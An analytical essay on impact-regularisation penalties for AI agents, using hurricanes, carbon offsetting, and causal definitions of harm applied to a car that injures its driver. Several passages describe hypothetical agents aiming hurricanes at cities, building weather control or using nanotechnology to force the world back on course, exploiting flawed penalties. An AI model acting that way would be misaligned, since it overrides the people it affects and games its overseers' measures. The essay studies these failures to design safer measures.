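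The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, which lists situations and the behaviour a designer would want in each. In "Chaotic Hurricanes", the agent has three options. It can do nothing, it can cool the data centre normally, which sends some hurricanes to uninhabited land of little economic value, or it can direct hurricanes at industrial countries because their greenhouse gases make the data centre harder to cool. None of these options raises the number of hurricanes. Filan wants the agent to cool the data centre normally.

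Filan based the case on Arbital's article on low impact, which lists "chaotic permissiveness" as a foreseeable problem. If every act will move all the air molecules anyway, an agent incurs no extra penalty for moving them where it wants. In a companion case, "Chaotic Weather", the agent could cause an ice age, which cools the data centre more efficiently and disturbs the molecules no more than ordinary cooling does. Filan suggests measuring the average momentum of the air in each region instead of tracking individual molecules, though averages and totals cause other problems with hurricanes.

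### Counting hurricanes

Suppose three hurricanes form in a season. Ashby and Barton have 1,000 homes each, each industrial city has 100,000, and a hurricane destroys every home in the place it hits.

| | Do nothing | Cool normally | Aim at industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the hurricanes land | Ashby and two empty coasts | Barton and two other empty coasts | Three industrial cities |
| Change in the number of hurricanes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
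| Places with a different outcome | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Harms the agent causes to inhabited places | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harms the agent prevents there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No option has any impact when measured by the total. A place-by-place comparison gives both kinds of cooling the same large impact, so an agent that has accepted the penalty for cooling normally has no reason not to aim the hurricanes. Only the causal count, which lists harms and preventions separately, distinguishes the two kinds of cooling.

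The total would be a better measure if it counted homes. Normal cooling would then have a net effect of zero, while aiming hurricanes at industry would destroy 299,000 more homes than doing nothing. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example of counting the wrong thing, in which an AI might find that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If its measure counts displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would count as a far smaller impact than shifting the orbits.

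Counting lost homes is not enough to judge what the agent did, though. Suppose the agent deliberately steers Ashby's hurricane to Barton because Barton's factories warm the river that supplies the data centre's cooling water. The net loss of homes is still zero, and the hurricanes land exactly where they would after normal cooling, but this time the agent chose who would be harmed.

A place-by-place measure also gives the agent a reason to control the weather. Arbital imagines an AI that uses tiny machines to paint cars. The machines then quietly build a weather-control system so that the AI's later acts will disturb nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact* also expected that, under any measure based on coarse features of the world, the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the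 AI.

### Countless harms in a chaotic world

The causal count does well in the table only because the table covers one season. Every later hurricane will also land somewhere it would not have landed otherwise, so thirty more hurricanes could add thirty harms to the list. Opening a window would do the same. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger may alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, changing who is born. If the agent is penalised for every such harm, it may do nothing. If the task is worth more than the penalty, the agent may instead do it by any method, because careful and reckless methods incur almost the same penalty, as with Arbital's count of affected variables.

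This objection also applies to counterfactual definitions. Each of those hurricanes passes the but-for test, so a place-by-place comparison with inaction detects all of them. Halpern's definition also permits holding some facts fixed, which can only add to the effects detected.

Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, doubts that there is a fact about which hurricanes would have happened without a given action. Suppose Annie flew across the Atlantic last year and a storm flooded a house this week. Whether the storm would have flooded the house if she had not flown depends on exactly what she would have done instead. She might have spent the weekend gardening, and then the weather would depend on how she moved her trowel. A designer can specify an agent's null action more precisely than "not flying", but no agent could work out the resulting weather.

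Averaging over possible futures does not help by itself. Suppose each of 100 coasts has a 10% chance of a hurricane whether or not the agent cools the data centre, and the weather in one case is independent of the weather in the other. For each coast, the chance that cooling causes a hurricane is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it prevents one is the same. On average, cooling causes nine hurricanes and prevents nine. One of Naiff and Goel's formulas takes the largest difference on any feature and then averages over futures. The chance that no coast differs between the two cases is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so this measure is practically at its maximum for every act.

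The solution is to work out each place's chances first and compare them afterwards:

P(hurricane if the agent acts) − P(hurricane if it does nothing) = P(the act causes one) − P(the act prevents one)

A hurricane that would come either way adds equally to both chances on the left, so it cancels. For normal cooling, the right-hand side is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If the agent steers a hurricane to Barton, the town's chance of being hit rises from 10% to 100%, a difference of 0.9. Comparing chances therefore amounts to making a causal count and then subtracting the harms prevented from the harms caused in the same place, before anyone knows which will happen.

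It matters when the designer calculates the penalty. Penalising a collision when it occurs gave the car in the red-light example a reason to brake. If the designer waits until a hurricane is over Barton, the chance of a hurricane there is 100%, while the chance under inaction is still 10%. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.9 for a storm that nobody could have foreseen when it turned on the cooling.

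Arbital raises the worry that counting only foreseeable effects would make it acceptable to release a poison as long as you don't know who will be hurt. It would not be acceptable if the measure adds up small risks. A poison that will kill one person in a town of 1,000 raises each resident's risk of death by 0.001, which adds up to one expected death. The worry is justified if the measure ignores small changes or records only the largest one.

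### Whether cancelling a risk cancels responsibility

The data centre may also emit carbon dioxide, which makes extreme weather more likely for everyone. If the agent then captures the same amount from the air, the risk returns to its earlier level, but the storms still hit different people than they otherwise would have. Philosophers who write about carbon offsetting disagree about whether someone who emits and then offsets has wronged the new victims.

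Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, argue that whether emitting and offsetting imposes risk on others depends on the form of the offset. They defend this view in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, a reply to the philosopher Orri Stefánsson. Suppose 100 people are in a lottery, and the one whose numbered ball is drawn from a bag will suffer a harm. If you shake the bag just before the draw, there is a 99% chance that you change who suffers, but everyone still has a 1% chance of being harmed, so you have imposed no risk on anyone.

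Barry and Cullity's argument has two premises. The first is that the risk an action imposes depends only on the possible outcomes, the harm in each and their probabilities. The second is that someone who emits greenhouse gas and removes enough of it at the right time leaves everyone's prospects unchanged. They compare this person with Meg, who releases toxin from her boat and runs an extractor in the same river. Greg releases toxin in one river but runs his extractor in another, so he worsens one town's prospects and improves another's. Stefánsson thinks that people who offset are like Greg. Barry and Cullity answer that although offsetting changes who will be harmed, nobody can say in advance who is more likely to lose than to gain.

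The second premise is only roughly true, because trees usually absorb the gas some time after it is emitted. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate by the philosopher John Broome that a lifetime's emissions cost about six months of life in total. They calculate that the loss falls to about four hours if the gas stays in the air for over 1,000 years and the offsets lag by one year. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) also stresses that the delay can increase risk. But the first premise is more vulnerable, because it makes the verdict depend on ignorance. The relevant probabilities are those supported by evidence that an agent can reasonably be expected to know. Someone who could see the balls and shook the bag until a particular person's number was on top would not be innocent in the same way.

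Byrne also defends carbon offsetting, but distinguishes the risk that someone will die from the risk that you will kill them. Suppose a gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using a revolver with four bullets in eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk of death from 4/8 to 4/6 but creates no risk that she will kill him. If she also steals a bullet, the risk returns to one half, and Byrne thinks she does not wrong Ben even if he dies. But if Annie fires into the air and stops someone else from doing the same, and her bullet falls on Ben, she has killed him, and preventing the other shot does not excuse her.

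Byrne's best guess at the reason is that mere risk is like money in a bank account. If someone pays $1,000 into an account and later takes $1,000 out, no particular dollars in it are theirs. Similarly, no particular part of Ben's risk belongs to Annie. Emissions also only raise the risk of a flood, so removing an equal amount of gas offsets them. But if Ben drinks toxin from Annie's boat, she has poisoned him, even if she filtered the same amount out of the lake.

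Offsetting also has to happen before the outcome of the risk is settled. Suppose a gunslinger is about to fire an eight-chambered revolver with four bullets at Ben. Annie steals two of the bullets, and Ben survives. Later that day, a second gunslinger has the same kind of revolver and four bullets. Annie replaces his revolver with a six-chambered one, and Ben dies. Ben's risk of death over the whole day was 3/4, the same as it would have been without her. She has still wronged him, because the first danger was over before she increased the second.

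Byrne's argument is weakest where it relies on our ability to recognise a killing, because a designer needs a definition, even though people may manage without one. When A beats B and leaves him immobile in a field, Byrne says that A kills B if B dies of cold, but not if lightning strikes him. Byrne suggests that killers create a risk of death by some relevant means, while others only increase a risk that already exists, but admits to not knowing in general which means are relevant.

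John, Askell and Wilkinson reject both defences in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. Emitting over the Atlantic in May and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June start separate chains of weather changes, and the second does not cancel the first. The offset therefore neither reverses the harm nor compensates its victims. They compare offsetting to a case in which Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety elsewhere, preventing at least as many deaths.

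Their argument depends on the premise that changing who suffers counts as harming the new victims, even when nobody could have predicted who they would be. They support it with the example of a machine that kills a random person in a nearby town, by some inscrutable process, whenever you press a button. Pressing the button clearly does harm, but it also raises every resident's risk, which shaking the lottery bag does not. The example therefore shows only that harm done through an obscure mechanism is still harm. They also argue that if people who offset their emissions do no harm, neither does anyone else who emits. This doesn't follow, because emissions without an offset raise people's risk. Their premise would also make far too many acts count as harmful. Barry and Cullity note that pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so probably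 changes who has accidents later.

John and colleagues have a better argument against judging by prospects alone. A mercenary fires several bullets upwards so that they fall on a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. As far as she can tell, the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly. Byrne can reply that the mercenary kills the people her bullets hit. Barry and Cullity can reply that the vest works partly by stopping her colleagues' bullets, and that nobody earns credit for preventing harm by others. Both replies rely on something other than each person's level of risk.

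John and colleagues also offer a proof that benefits to other people can never excuse a wrong. Suppose an offset can excuse some minor wrong. If wrongs lie on a scale without large gaps, and a negligible increase in seriousness never determines whether an offset can excuse a wrong, then small steps lead from the minor wrong to murder, and an offset could excuse that too. Byrne could block the argument by drawing a line between raising a risk and killing, but then no offset could excuse an act that carried even a tiny chance of killing someone yourself.

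Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that offsets probably move harms around, but argues that this is unavoidable and need not be unjust. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* replies that not emitting is a defensible default. An inaction baseline has a similar default, which is to do nothing, but an agent that does nothing will never cool the data centre.

### What a measure may net

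Marvin's case shows the problem with an impact measure that offsets harm to some people with benefits to others. Suppose his donation prevents seven deaths and the penalty is one point per death.

| How the measure combines deaths | Donate | Donate and burn the house |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the net change | 7 | 1 |
| Net losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Net losses, with credit for net gains | −7 | −1 |
| Losses person by person | 0 | 6 |

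On the first line, burning the house lowers the penalty, and on the second it adds nothing. On the third, it adds six points, but the agent is also rewarded for preventing deaths wherever it can, so the penalty becomes a second task that could lead the agent to interfere with everyone. Only the last line discourages the arson without rewarding interference. Truncated relative reachability also ignores gains, but it compares states of the world instead of people.

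With uncertain outcomes, the person-by-person penalty is

Σᵢ max(pᵢ − p′ᵢ, 0)

where pᵢ is the chance that person i suffers the harm if the agent carries out its plan, and p′ᵢ is the chance if it does nothing. The agent can cancel a risk to someone by reducing the same person's risk, but not by helping anyone else. The penalty is zero for normal cooling and also for Meg. Greg pays for the risk he adds to the first river. (A harm and a benefit that both actually happen to one person raise a further question, which the case of an injured driver brings out.)

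If the agent captures its emissions before the added risk has done any harm, it should get its penalty back, as Byrne's condition requires. Otherwise it would have no reason to capture them. But it should not be able to save up credit from dangers that have already passed.

Barry and Cullity identify another kind of credit that a designer should not give. Suppose a town pays a man to extract 100 units of toxin from its river, and he does so and then releases 100 units from his boat. The river is as toxic as if he had done nothing. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* describes their "Moralized Baseline" as the world in which the man does the work he owes but does not go boating. An agent whose task is to clean the river needs the same baseline, because with an inaction baseline it could put back all the toxin it had removed without a penalty.

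Barry and Cullity also refuse credit to a boater who pays a neighbour to stay at home. Berkey finds this too strict if the boater could have spent the same $100 on running an extractor. The strict rule is safer for an AI agent, because credit for stopping other people's pollution would give the agent a reason to manage their behaviour.

The person-by-person penalty still fails to penalise the mercenary if her shots and the thrown vest count as one plan. A designer could add a causal rule for harms that can be traced back to the agent's act, such as those from a bullet or a toxin, and use prospects for effects that pass through the weather. This is close to Byrne's division and has the same unclear boundary.

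A harder problem is choosing whose forecasts the measure should use. If the agent becomes able to predict hurricanes months ahead, it will know that normal cooling sends a hurricane to Barton instead of Ashby, and the penalty for every way of cooling will rise again. Arbital warns that a measure can work while the AI is weak and then fail once the AI has a better model of the world. If the designer instead bases the probabilities only on what human forecasters know, the agent can steer a hurricane to Barton without raising the penalty.

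One possible remedy is to use the agent's own forecasts but compare its cooling schedule with one drawn at random from all the schedules that cool equally well. A schedule chosen to send a hurricane to Barton would stand out, because few of the others would send one there. This comparison would miss any harm common to every schedule, such as the carbon dioxide, so the designer would still need to compare the agent's schedule with inaction for effects that human forecasters can predict.

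## The car that injures its driver to avoid a worse crash

An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard gives drivers 10 seconds to take control, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. Instead, it steers into the safety fence beside the road and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured both Bob and the other driver much more severely. Bob says that the car harmed him and that, if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back into his lane without getting hurt.

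Beckers and colleagues begin *A Causal Analysis of Harm* with a car that injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. The hurricanes hurt some people and spared others, so a penalty that counts each person's losses separately could distinguish the two groups. Here a single act both injures and protects the same person. Bob is better off than if the car had done nothing, so that penalty is zero, even though the car's manoeuvre injured him.

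### The causal model and the definition

Let C be 1 if a stationary car is in the way, and let F be 1 if Bob's car steers for the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH is 1 if it hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. O is the outcome for Bob: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury from the fence and 0 for the injury from the worse crash. The equations are

F = C
FH = F
CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, and otherwise CH = 0
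O = 0.5 if FH = 1, O = 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1, and O = 1 if both are 0

There is a stationary car, so C, F and FH are 1, CH is 0 and O is 0.5. Researchers also apply such models to working systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses one to explain the failures of an autonomous-car system.

Beckers and colleagues add a utility u for each outcome (here, u = O) and a default utility d. The default is a level of welfare that serves as a standard, and an outcome can be a harm only if its utility is below d. Unlike a baseline, d need not be the utility that any particular alternative would have produced. An act X = x harms a person if, for some alternative act x′, the actual outcome o meets H1 and H2. The act *strictly* harms the person if o also meets H3 for the same x′.

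- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of o rather than of some better outcome o′.
- **H3.** If the act had been x′, and nothing else had been held fixed, the outcome o″ would have been at least as good as the actual one: u(o) ≤ u(o″).

H1 is meant to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. *Causal Accounts of Harming* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2022) discusses a well-known example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, H1 is not met and there is no harm.

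H2 uses Halpern's definition of an actual cause. In Bob's case, we hold fixed the fact that his car did not hit the stationary car (CH = 0). If we then set F to 0, the car hits nothing and Bob is unhurt. The table assumes a default of 1, meaning Bob is entitled to expect no injury. It includes a third value of F for alerting Bob, and covers both Bob's claim that he could have avoided the crash and the manufacturer's claim that he could not.

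| Alternative to the fence | Outcome with CH held at 0 | Outcome with nothing held fixed | H1 and H2 | H3 | Verdict on hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | Met | Not met | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert Bob, who avoids the crash | 1 | 1 | Met | Met | Strict harm |
| Alert Bob, who reacts too late | 1 | 0 | Met | Not met | Harm, but not strict harm |

H3 therefore changes the verdict when the alternative is doing nothing or giving a useless warning. Without H3, steering into the fence would be as much a harm as it is when a warning would have saved Bob. Under the same definition, doing nothing would have been a strict harm, because steering into the fence would have given Bob 0.5 instead of 0. Beckers and colleagues show more generally that whenever an act is a harm but not a strict harm relative to some alternative, that alternative would have been a strict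 harm. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its policy harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified.

Under the definition, Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options to include. The manufacturer built a car that can only steer for the fence or do nothing, and Bob thinks that alerting him should also be an option. The definition doesn't settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to.

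### How much H2 adds to a simple comparison

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues translate this into three conditions: the act and the outcome happened, the alternative act would have led to a different outcome, and the person would have had a higher utility in that outcome. The definition holds nothing fixed and uses no default. Only the third column of the table matters, so the fence harms Bob if and only if a warning would have saved him.

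These are the same verdicts as for strict harm. If the outcome is below the default, the two accounts can disagree about an alternative only when switching to it would leave the person's welfare unchanged, as when a drone bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill anyway. In Bob's case, the causal definition adds only the category of harm that isn't strict.

That category depends on a questionable choice of variables. Suppose we leave out FH and CH and let O depend directly on F and C. If we then set F to 0 and hold C at 1, Bob suffers the worse crash, and no choice of facts to hold fixed gives him a better outcome. Hitting the fence rather than doing nothing then doesn't count as harm. The original verdict relies on imagining that the car drives straight at a stationary car without hitting it, which is as odd as Halpern's train on neither track.

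Beckers and colleagues are not consistent about this. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty from drowning by pulling her out by the arm, and accidentally breaks it. They conclude that if Veronica could only do this or not rescue Betty at all, she did not harm her, because the only other outcome is drowning. But we could add a variable for whether Betty drowns and an outcome in which she is unhurt, as they did for Bob, then hold fixed that she doesn't drown, remove the rescue and find her arm intact. With a default of no injury, the rescue would harm her, though not strictly harm her.

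Carlson and colleagues describe a case, "Many Threats," with essentially the same structure as Bob's, and judge that it involves no harm. They use it to argue against a causal account on which an act harms people by causing a state they would have been better off without. Beckers and colleagues reply that there is harm. The disagreement matters little to a designer who uses strict harm, because under that measure the car didn't harm Bob by choosing the fence over the worse crash.

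Another of Carlson and colleagues' cases shows why the definition includes both an alternative act and an alternative outcome. Barney has a painful disease and takes pill A but not pill B, because he thinks A alone will cure him completely. It cures him only partly. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing could have helped. Barney's partial cure is worse than the default of full health, and taking A caused it, so a definition that required only those two conditions would count taking A as a harm. But taking A rather than not taking it caused a partial cure rather than no cure, which is an improvement, so H2 fails and taking A is not a harm.

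### Amounts and probabilities

An impact penalty needs an amount. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount of harm, relative to an alternative act and the better outcome o′ that it gives under H2, as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm is then the largest value over all the alternatives and all the facts that one may hold fixed. Because of the minimum, a person is not blamed for failing to reach an impossible standard. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the utility of a tip is its size in dollars divided by 100, and the default tip is 20%. Alice has only $5 in cash and tips $1. The harm to the waiter is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have given more than $5. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 does no harm.

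The formula gives the strange result that steering into the fence harms Bob as much as doing nothing would. With a default of 1 and the manufacturer's two options, steering into the fence has a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because holding CH at 0 gives an outcome of 1. Doing nothing would have a harm of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the best alternative is the fence. A car that minimised this quantity would therefore be indifferent between the fence and the worse crash.

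Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of the formula because they think it rarely matters, though they mention that one could set the amount to zero whenever H3 fails. It matters here, because with H3 the amount is zero for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing, so the car steers into the fence. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, calls the formula without H3 "max harm" because it compares what happened with the best result possible under any alternative act and any choice of facts to hold fixed.

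The difference is larger when the car is unsure whether Bob would react in time. Suppose it estimates a probability q that he would avoid the crash if alerted. Without H3, hitting the fence has a harm of 0.5 whether or not Bob could have avoided the crash. Alerting him has an expected harm of 0.5(1 − q), since a failed warning leaves him with a utility of 0 when hitting the fence would have given him 0.5. With H3, hitting the fence has an expected harm of only 0.5q, because it is a strict harm only if the warning would have worked. The numbers in brackets are the expected utility or expected harm of hitting the fence, followed by that of alerting Bob.

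| What the car aims for | Choice if q = 10% | Choice if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | Fence (0.5, 0.1) | Alert (0.5, 0.9) |
| Least harm, default 1 | Alert (0.5, 0.45) | Alert (0.5, 0.05) |
| Least strict harm, default 1 | Fence (0.05, 0.45) | Alert (0.45, 0.05) |
| Least strict harm, default 0.5 | Fence (0, 0.45) | Fence (0, 0.05) |

Without H3, the car would hand over to Bob even if he then had a 90% chance of suffering the worse crash. With H3 and a default of 1, it makes the same choices as a car that maximises Bob's expected utility. If the designer lowers the default to 0.5, so that an injury from a fence counts as acceptable, the car chooses the fence unless the warning is certain to work.

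*Quantifying Harm* uses the default in the same way in a medical example. Medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient or, with a small probability, kills them. If the default is full health, minimising harm favours surgery. But if the patient has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, minimising harm favours the medication, however small the risk of dying in surgery. Beckers and colleagues regard this result as an advantage because it captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when an alternative is guaranteed to be good enough. The result is less attractive when someone other than the patient chooses the default.

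H3 doesn't solve every problem with the formula. Suppose a parent must choose which of two children will live. According to Beckers and colleagues, choosing the first child strictly harms the parent, because we can hold fixed that the first child lives, switch the choice to the second, and imagine both alive. H3 is satisfied because the other choice would have been equally bad. Now suppose a robot can catch either of two falling vases, but not both, and its owner gets a utility of 0.5 for each vase saved. With a default of 1, catching one vase has a strict harm of 0.5 by the same reasoning. Catching neither also has a strict harm of 0.5, because the robot could have saved one. The measure therefore doesn't favour catching a vase, whereas a comparison that holds nothing fixed would.

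### Weighting small risks and adding up harms

The obvious way to deal with uncertainty is to multiply each harm by its probability, but Beckers and colleagues think that this sometimes gives unreasonable answers. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. They give a quick arrival a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. Expected utility and expected harm both favour driving slowly, but most people drive at the limit and want a driverless car to do the same. They therefore replace each probability with a weight:

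Σᵤ w(Pr(u)) · QH(u)

Here u is a context that fixes everything outside the model, QH(u) is the amount of harm in that context, and w is the weighting function. If w maps a probability of one in two million to zero, the fast car does less weighted harm.

The weighting also explains a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People tend to think that one premature death is a greater harm than five million moderate headaches, and that exposing each of five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one death. But they don't mind if five million people each take that risk by driving to buy headache medication. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate an unfamiliar risk, such as that of a poisonous gas leak.

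This may describe how people judge risks, but it is a poor rule for a manufacturer. In a billion trips, driving at the limit would cause about 500 more deaths than driving at 80% of it, and a weight of zero would leave all of them out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a policy-maker has to consider what the weights should be as well as what weights people use.

They also propose adding an extra penalty if a group named in advance suffers much more harm on average than everyone else. Without it, a policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random gets the same score as one that harms 1,000 people from the same poor minority.

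Finding actual causes may be slow. In the worst case, the time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables, while the but-for test is much faster. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter, but a car with 8 seconds to act would need a small model.

### Contrasts and events

Bob and the manufacturer could both be right if harm depends on what the act is compared with. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) defends this view. It holds that an event c harms a person, relative to a contrast c\*, if c rather than c\* causes an outcome e rather than e\*, and e leaves the person worse off than e\* would have. Northcott reads "causes" counterfactually, so e\* is what would have followed from c\*. Hitting the fence harmed Bob compared with a successful warning, but benefited him compared with inaction. On this view, whether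 an act is harmful has an objective answer only once we fix the contrast.

Northcott supports the view with a case where the same act creates a danger and protects someone from it. Captain shouts "Fire!" to Assistant, who shoots at Victim. Victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. In one version, a crowd was about to carry Victim away, and Assistant would never have fired without the order. The alternative to shouting is then giving no order, so the shout did not save Victim. In the other version, Captain was about to give a silent signal but shouted on impulse instead. Compared with the silent signal, the shout did save Victim.

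*Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account of harm against Norcross's similar view that harm depends on context, and argues that in many cases it is simply a fact that an act harmed someone. Whichever view is right, a designer has to choose a comparison, because the agent can't calculate a penalty without one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* makes the comparison explicit in its measure of "causal harm", which is how bad the outcome of the agent's decision would be in cases where a baseline decision would have led to a harmless outcome. Bob's situation is one of these cases if the baseline is alerting him and he would have reacted in time, but not if the baseline is doing nothing.

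Matthew Hanser rejects comparisons of welfare altogether. In Hanser's account, a person suffers a harm by undergoing a certain kind of event, such as losing a basic good, whether or not the resulting state is bad. Bob suffers a harm when the fence injures him, whatever would otherwise have happened. One of Hanser's arguments uses the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who shatters his legs in an accident and later receives better, bionic ones. The accident benefits him in the long run, but surely it harmed him at first.

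Northcott replies that the accident reduces the man's welfare if we measure it just after the accident, and increases it if we measure it after the operation. This doesn't help with Bob, because the worse crash would have happened at almost the same moment as the collision with the fence. At every later time, he is better off than if the car had done nothing. A comparison with inaction therefore can't show his injury as a loss, whatever period it covers.

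Northcott also objects that if a harm is just a momentary event, a blow that blinds someone for a day is the same harm as one that blinds them for life. Hanser can treat the blindness as one long event, with the amount of harm depending on its duration. But Northcott thinks this loses the difference between the act of harming and the resulting state.

Other accounts of harm face similar choices. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, proposes that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. This is very close to an inaction baseline, and it implies that the car doesn't harm its driver. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being, as an alternative to both the causal and the counterfactual accounts. Eli Pitcovski bases harm on explanation instead of causation. Risberg,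 Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski’s explanation-based account of harm*, ask whether an event can explain the absence of a good state only if the state would have been present without the event. They argue that either answer causes problems for the account, so replacing causation with explanation doesn't avoid the but-for question.

### The broken arm and the surgeon

To see what each approach would mean for an agent, suppose a robot takes Veronica's place and finds Betty in the river. It can do nothing, pull her out by the arm and break it, or take a second longer and lift her out unhurt. Her utility is 0 if she drowns, 0.5 with a broken arm and 1 if she is unhurt.

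| Penalty | Do nothing | Pull by the arm | Lift gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One point per injury that the robot inflicts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict harm, default 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Comparing outcomes with inaction doesn't penalise the robot for breaking Betty's arm, because both rescues leave her better off than drowning. If the robot gains anything by finishing a second sooner, it will pull her out by the arm. Penalising each injury the robot causes distinguishes the two rescues. But if a gentle rescue is impossible, the robot incurs a smaller penalty by letting her drown. The same rule would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision to save a life unless the reward for the operation outweighed the penalty. If the designer counted only injuries that the car inflicts by steering, the rule would also make Bob's car drive into the stationary car.

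Hanser could reply that a surgeon may be right to make an incision even if it is a harm. That is a good reply for a theory of harm, since many harms are justified, but it doesn't help with a penalty, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the incision whether or not we call it a harm.

Strict harm gives a better result in this case. It penalises the rough rescue because a gentler one was available. If there were no gentler one, there would be no penalty and the robot would pull Betty out by the arm. The inaction baseline would need a similar change, such as comparing each rescue with the least injurious way to carry it out. For the surgeon, the comparison would be with the smallest incision that would still save the patient.

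None of the three penalties accounts for consent. In the article that contains Betty's case, Shiffrin argues that preventing a greater harm can justify injuring someone without their consent, but giving them a benefit can't. In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man drops cubes of gold from a plane as gifts to people on an island, and one breaks a recipient's arm. The recipient may be better off overall but, unlike Betty, has a complaint.

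Measuring welfare on a single scale hides this complaint. If the gold is worth more to the recipient than the arm, the outcome is better than both inaction and any default based on life before the gift. Beckers and colleagues deliberately combine everything that matters to a person into the one variable O, but a designer could instead give bodily safety its own outcome variable and default. The gold would then not count towards the recipient's bodily safety, so dropping it would be a strict harm. Steering into the fence would still not be a strict harm compared with doing nothing, because the fence protected Bob from a worse injury of the same kind. This would stop an agent from using unrelated benefits to offset injuries.

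### What the default decides

Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs with a customer who leaves a waiter no tip. The causal structure is the same, and the utilities can be too. But it sounds right to say that the customer harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and not in a European country where nobody expects one. Only the default differs between these cases, so it alone determines whether the definition finds harm, and the definition gives no general method for choosing it.

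In Bob's case, the default matters less. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on a default of no injury and still disagree about whether he could have avoided the crash. That is partly a factual question, which engineers could investigate by testing how drivers react to a sudden warning. The default changes the verdict only if it is lowered to 0.5 or less, because H1 then fails and hitting the fence does not count as harm, even if a warning would certainly have saved Bob.

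There is little need to lower the default for people who are already in danger. Beckers and colleagues think it defensible to set Betty's default at the utility of drowning, since all that matters to her is getting out alive. But with that default, a rescuer could break any number of her bones and it would not count as harm. A default of no injury is safer, because the formula already limits the harm to what the rescuer could have prevented, and under H3 an injury does not count as harm if no available alternative would have avoided it.

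A high default causes trouble in other cases, though. Suppose Batman again keeps his golf clubs, and Eve robs Robin, but she would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin, because being robbed is worse than the default and Batman's gift would have prevented it. Richens and colleagues regard this as another failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues reply that harm is morally neutral, so saying that Batman harmed Robin doesn't mean he is to blame.

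An impact penalty isn't neutral in that way, because the agent will act to avoid it. If every outcome below the default counts against an agent that could have prevented it, the agent has a reason to prevent all such outcomes, even those that result from other people's choices. Inaction baselines are meant to prevent this kind of interference. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by using a default action instead of a default utility, so an agent that performs the default action never counts as doing harm. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who prescribes a standard medication to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction. The doctor followed the guidelines, so the prescription is the natural default action, but it clearly harmed the patient.

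The default also determines the result in a well-known case where a hospital could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five dying patients. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that Billy and the patients continue in their current state of health. They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. But if "current state" means being ill and alive, each patient's death is worse than the default, and taking Billy's organs would have prevented it. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, leaving Billy alone would then harm all five patients. The conclusion that it harms nobody follows only if the patients' default is the expected course of their disease, which is what an inaction baseline would use.

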